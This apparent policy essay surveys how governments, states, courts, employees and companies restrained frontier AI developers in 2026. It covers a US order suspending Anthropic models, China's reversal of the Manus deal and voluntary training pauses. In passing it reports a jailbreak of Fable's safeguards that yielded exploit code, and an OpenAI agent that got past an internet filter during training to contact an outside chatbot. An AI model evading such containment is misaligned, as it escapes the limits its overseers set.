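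Signing a joint statement carries little risk, so it is weak evidence that the signatories would stay together. A fund to compensate members for retaliation, set up before anyone needed it, would be better evidence. So would a member turning down an American offer of easier chip licences because the offer excluded its partners. The clearest evidence would be the EU ordering an unsafe American model off its market, Japan, India and Britain doing the same, and all of them keeping the ban after the United States imposed its first retaliatory tariffs.

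## What can restrain developers from inside their own countries

Foreign governments can make reckless development more expensive, but any international rule would still depend on the developer's own government to enforce it. In 2026 the US and Chinese governments each forced an AI company to reverse something it had done, though neither was trying to slow the race to AGI.

### How Washington switched off two models

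On 9 June 2026 Anthropic released two versions of one model. Claude Fable 5, with strong safeguards, went to the public, and Mythos 5, with fewer, went to a small group of partners who defend computer networks. Three days later, the US government ordered the company to block all foreign nationals from both versions, including its own foreign employees, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). Anthropic could not check nationality in real time, so it turned both off for everyone.

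The order was a letter from the Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick. It required Anthropic to get an export licence before any foreign person could use the models, as Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) explains. The Commerce Department can send such a letter without the public consultation that a new regulation requires, according to Lawfare. Just Security notes that the department had often used these letters to restrict chip exports to China, but not to control a model.

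The government acted after researchers at Amazon found a way round Fable's safeguards. They got the model to identify software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that several weaker models could do the same, which makes the order look like an overreaction. Anthropic was judging its own product, though it says government testers agreed its safeguards were extremely strong.

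The department let approved American organizations use Mythos again on 26 June and dropped the licence requirement for both versions on 30 June, 18 days after imposing it, according to Axios' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5* (2026). In return, Anthropic agreed to look for security risks, report malicious activity and work with the government on its future models. *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) reports that Lutnick kept the right to reimpose the restrictions.

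Anthropic obeyed within hours, although the legal basis was new and uncertain. The department cited a 2018 law on emerging technology and a rule about exports that might help military intelligence agencies in countries such as China and Russia. Yet the letter covered foreigners from every country. It also treated using a model over the internet as an export. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* points out that a user sends a question and gets an answer but never receives the model. In three opinions between 2009 and 2014, the department had told businesses that remote access to software was not an export.

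The department could argue that a rival can copy some of a model's abilities by training another model on its answers, a method called distillation. But its own rules let foreigners in the United States receive finished software, even though a skilled engineer can sometimes reconstruct the source code from it. The Next Web (2026) reported that an American customer with staff in Canada challenged the order in court on 23 June. The department withdrew the order a week later, so the court may never decide whether the department had the power to issue it.

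A government that can do this could easily enforce a treaty against a public model. Stopping a training run would be harder. The June letter did not require Anthropic to stop training, and export law is poorly suited to this because a company could train a model with American staff and sell nothing abroad. In 2023 President Biden issued an order under the Defense Production Act, a Korean War law, that required developers to report very large training runs. Trump revoked it on his first day back in office. Congress would probably have to pass a licensing law before the United States could promise other countries a halt that would survive in court.

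The government can also restrain a developer without issuing an order. Two weeks after the letter to Anthropic, OpenAI limited its GPT-5.6 model to approved partners at the government's request. But officials can use the same influence against a company that wants to limit how its models are used. LBC's *Anthropic disables top-tier AI models after US government orders limiting foreign access* reports that Anthropic's supply-chain designation followed its refusal to let the military use its models for domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons.

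### What Beijing can order

China used its power most clearly in 2026 in the case of Manus, which makes an AI agent. Manus began in China, moved to Singapore, and sold itself to Meta in December 2025 for more than $2 billion. In March, Chinese regulators summoned its two founders to Beijing and then barred them from leaving the country. That spring, China's economic planning agency ordered Manus and Meta to cancel the sale, according to Business Standard's *China orders Meta to unwind $2 billion acquisition of AI startup Manus*.

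A person briefed on China's decision to block Meta's acquisition of Manus thought it was mainly a warning, because finished deals are hard to undo (The Decoder, *China blocks Meta's $2 billion acquisition of AI startup Manus*). But in August Manus announced that it was becoming independent again (ChinaTechNews.com, *Manus splits from Meta after China orders reversal of $2bn deal*, 2026). Beijing wanted to keep the technology rather than make it safer. Still, if it can enforce its orders on an American-owned company registered in Singapore, it can certainly enforce them on a developer in Hangzhou.

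Beijing can also control a developer's funding. It now reportedly requires state approval for American investment in Moonshot AI, StepFun and ByteDance, according to IBTimes UK's *How China Stopped Meta's $2B+ Manus AI Deal*.

Chinese rules on AI products are stricter than American ones in some ways. Since August 2023, a company offering a generative AI service that could influence public opinion has had to pass a security assessment and register its algorithm. But the rules exempt models that a company develops without offering them to the public, so they do not cover training or internal testing.

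Nothing in Beijing's published plans suggests that it wants to slow down. In August 2025 the State Council set a target of more than 70% adoption of AI agents and smart devices by 2027, and more than 90% by 2030. Xi's call in Shenzhen for AI to remain under human control is compatible with that plan and does not commit China to holding development back. If Chinese leaders changed their minds, they could act quickly because no opposition party or independent court could block them. Foreigners would struggle to find out whether companies had obeyed.

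### A promise in Washington and laws in the states

On 29 September 2026 Trump and the heads of Google, Meta, Nvidia, Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. It is voluntary and creates no new regulatory requirements, according to *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026). Each company promised to monitor its models during training and use, and to have an internal team check that the monitoring works. An outside auditor would also check the monitoring, and a committee of the company's board would receive the findings.

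*Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) summed up the accord's terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves". That summary is a little unfair, because the accord covers training, which most AI laws don't. But the accord names no common auditor or test method, as Business Standard's *US AI accord* points out, so two companies could pass very different audits. The signatories accepted that it "may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations", according to The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders*.

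State laws ask for less in some respects, but a state can enforce them:

| | White House accord | California's SB 53 | New York's RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | Signed 29 September 2026 | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 |
| Main duty | Controls, an internal team, an outside auditor and a board committee | Publish a safety framework and a report on each new frontier model | Publish and follow a safety plan |
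| Serious incidents | Fix the problems found | Tell the state within 15 days, or an authority within 24 hours if lives are in immediate danger | Tell the state within 72 hours |
| Maximum penalty | None | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for a repeat |

The fines are tiny for a company like OpenAI, which takes in $1 million about every eight minutes at the revenue Axios reported in September. The duty to report matters more, because it gives a public official information that a company might prefer to keep to itself. California's law also requires the largest developers to summarize for the state the catastrophic risks from models they use only internally, and it protects employees who report such dangers. But it defines a serious incident mainly by death, injury or a greater risk of catastrophe, so it probably would not have required OpenAI to report the break-in at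 Australia's Medicare portal. Illinois, Colorado and Texas have AI laws too, and National Law Review's *Blue Wave, New AI Rules?* expects them to keep setting the standard companies must meet.

State officials can also use older powers. When OpenAI changed its corporate structure in October 2025, the attorneys general of Delaware and California required it to keep a safety committee that could halt the release of a model. Such a committee has stronger legal backing than the one in the White House accord, because a state official can go to court if the company ignores the agreement.

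### What the midterm elections changed

Federal officials had begun investigating AI developers before the elections. In September, an official told Reuters that the Federal Trade Commission, which polices unfair and deceptive business practices, was investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other developers. Senator Josh Hawley, a Republican, had opened an inquiry into OpenAI over the Hugging Face breach.

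Democrats won both houses of Congress on 3 November, according to *What the 'Blue Wave' in the 2026 U.S. midterm election means* (Franzen, 2026). From January 2027 they will run the committees and can issue subpoenas, which are legal orders to testify or hand over documents. An American committee would not have to accept a refusal from Altman, as the Australian committee that wanted to question him did. Democratic committee leaders in the House have already asked five frontier developers to report safety incidents to Congress within 48 hours of detecting them, though the developers are not yet required to comply.

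Passing a law will be harder. On the morning after the vote, *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy* (Hashim, 2026) suggested that Democrats might end up with 56 of the 100 Senate seats and 261 of the 435 House seats. They would then need four Republican senators to reach the 60 votes that most bills require. *How Democrats’ midterm gains could reshape the political landscape for AI* (Revell, 2026) points out that Trump also keeps his veto. Overriding it takes a two-thirds vote in each house, so Democrats would need 11 Republican senators and 29 Republican representatives.

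Hashim expects a law in early 2027 requiring developers of the most powerful models to pass tests and get approval, and he thinks Trump might sign it. National Law Review warns that many proposals may not become law before the 2028 elections, partly because Democrats disagree about licensing and liability. The second forecast seems safer because Trump has firmly opposed slowing down. But Congress is now unlikely to override the state laws, because Democrats generally want federal rules to be a minimum that states can exceed.

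Voters also restricted developers directly, approving 46 of 47 decided local measures to limit or ban data centres, according to The Standard's *Tech backlash and diplomacy*. Cato Institute's *Three Things the Midterm Election Tells Us About AI* adds that 21 of the successful measures were in Ohio and that some only changed approval or zoning rules. Many voters were worried about electricity and water, not AGI. Even so, Hashim reports that Goldman Sachs warned investors temporary bans could affect about 45% of planned American data centre expansion. Some of that construction may move elsewhere, including abroad. Google has announced a $15 billion expansion in Malaysia.

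### What lawsuits can reach

A victim can sue a developer without waiting for Congress to pass a new law. In August 2025 the parents of a California teenager sued OpenAI, alleging that ChatGPT had contributed to his suicide. The company introduced parental controls the next month. A lawsuit can therefore change a product before any judge rules, especially when the harm is easy to understand and the publicity is bad.

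A draft bill by Representative Lori Trahan, the CLAIM Act, would make a developer liable when its system does something that would be unlawful if a person did it. A company harmed by a break-in that nobody intended would have less need to show what the developer's staff meant to happen.

Liability works badly for the largest disasters because a company cannot pay more than it is worth. American regulators value preventing one death at roughly $13 million. At that price, a developer worth $1.4 trillion, the valuation OpenAI was seeking in September, could pay for about 108,000 deaths, and its owners would pay nothing for any beyond that. Compulsory insurance would make developers pay for some of the risk in advance, but no insurer could cover the end of civilization. Courts can sometimes forbid an act before it does harm, but a plaintiff would have to prove that a particular training run was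 about to cause serious injury, and experts disagree about that.

### Employees and company pauses

Researchers who can build frontier models are scarce, so their employers have to listen to them. In 2018 about 4,000 Google employees signed a petition against a Pentagon project that used AI to analyse drone footage, and Google did not renew the contract. Other companies took over the work. In November 2023 more than 700 of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees threatened to leave unless the board reinstated Sam Altman, the chief executive it had just dismissed, and he returned within days. Only the Google protest sought to restrain the company, and employees who own shares in their employer have a financial reason not to seek restraint.

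In July 2026 employees called for a more controlled pace in a letter titled *Pacing the Frontier*. Two months later Amodei published an essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*, that proposed placing outside evaluators inside AI companies, coordinating the industry's pace, and cooperating globally. Anthropic committed to the evaluators without waiting for anyone else. Altman promised that OpenAI would do the same, while Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, suggested that an industry-wide slowdown was unnecessary.

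By then OpenAI and Anthropic had both stopped some of their own work. Much of it was reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and error from rewards:

| Company, 2026 | What it stopped | For how long |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, August | Reinforcement learning to prepare its latest models for release | Two weeks |
| OpenAI, August | Its largest planned reinforcement learning run | Until 28 August |
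| Anthropic, August | Outside cybersecurity tests and its riskier training environments | Several weeks for the training environments |
| OpenAI, September | Other training, testing and use with tools for its most capable models | Until it was confident in its new safeguards |

These pauses followed real incidents and probably cost the companies money, so they were more than publicity. OpenAI's September pause, the broadest of the four, came after an agent got past an internet filter during training and contacted an outside chatbot. But OpenAI alone decided when its safeguards were good enough, and no American law gave an outsider the right to inspect its computers and confirm that the work had stopped.

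Evaluators inside the company could fix part of this problem because they could see whether a training run was active, which outsiders cannot confirm from a press release. Their value would depend on who chose them, whether the company could dismiss them, and whether they could tell a regulator what they saw. An evaluator bound to secrecy could reassure the company's board, but not its competitors or China.

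### Restraint while a rival races

According to The Standard's editorial, the White House regards slowing down as a one-sided concession to China. This is a strong objection to a long halt, because if Chinese developers are up to nine months behind, a nine-month American halt could erase the entire lead. A two-week pause would use up about 5% of it, and a duty to report incidents would use up almost none. The 18-day suspension in June shortened the lead by less than 18 days, because it stopped people from using a model but did not require Anthropic to stop training the next one.

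OpenAI, Anthropic and Google compete more with one another than with Chinese developers, and a company that pauses alone may lose customers to an American competitor within weeks. A national law can slow all of them together. It would end the race among American companies without China's agreement.

Some domestic measures could benefit both rivals. A developer that tests its agents more carefully is less likely to have them break into a Chinese bank or an American hospital. Stronger protection against theft slows American companies slightly, but also makes their models harder for a competitor to copy.

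Another reply is that national rules create the tests and offices that a treaty would need. IAEA nuclear inspections, for example, start from each country's own accounts of its nuclear material. For AI, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a testing office in the Commerce Department, has examined Fable's safeguards, and California and New York are learning how to collect incident reports. Anthropic hopes its work with the government will offer the beginnings of a template for global coordination.

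Part of that work is a common scale for jailbreaks, which are ways round a model's safeguards. Anthropic, Amazon, Microsoft and Google are drafting it with other partners. The current proposal scores each jailbreak on four points:

- how much it adds to what an attacker could already do;
- how many kinds of attack it helps with;
- how little effort it takes to turn into an attack;
- how easily someone else could find it.

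The United States and China could use a scale like this to decide which incidents to report through their new channel. But it measures misuse, so they would need a different scale for an agent that escapes without anyone's help. American tests would reassure the Chinese government only if Chinese experts could repeat them. National offices therefore make a treaty quicker to carry out, but they do little to make either government want one. The new Congress may make agreement harder, because its incoming committee chairs want tighter limits on China's access to chips.

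### Routes for people outside the two countries

Foreigners cannot vote in American elections or donate to candidates, and they have little say in American decisions about AI. The June suspension showed this when users around the world lost access to Fable overnight. Some European lawmakers called the power to cut off access a "kill switch" and wanted the EU to depend less on American models.

Foreigners harmed by an American developer can sometimes sue in American courts. After gas from a pesticide plant killed thousands of people in Bhopal, India, in 1984, victims sued the plant's American parent company, Union Carbide, in the United States. A New York judge sent the case to India in 1986, and the company settled there three years later for $470 million. People harmed by an AI agent running on a server in California would have a better argument for keeping their case in an American court,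 because the harmful act would have begun in the United States, but they would still need evidence from the developer.

Foreign governments and victims can also give evidence to American regulators and to Congress. A congressional committee could, for example, use Australia's server logs to check what OpenAI said about the Medicare break-in, and then subpoena the company's internal records. This may be the most useful route for a friendly government, because it relies on existing American power and requires no threat.

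Foreign investors could gain some influence if the developers sell shares to the public. Anthropic filed confidentially for a stock market listing in May 2026. After a listing, large investors such as Norway's sovereign wealth fund, which owns about 1.5% of the world's listed shares, could ask for independent audits and vote against directors who refused. But founders of technology companies often keep most of the votes, so investors might only be able to embarrass them.

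Foreigners have fewer ways to influence developers in China. A foreign victim could sue there but could not count on the court to be independent of the government, and foreign journalists and campaigners have little access to developers. Other governments can raise incidents directly with Beijing or set conditions for Chinese companies that want to sell in their markets, as the EU does through its AI Act. Scientists can share test methods and warnings with Chinese colleagues, who may be able to reach officials whom foreigners cannot.
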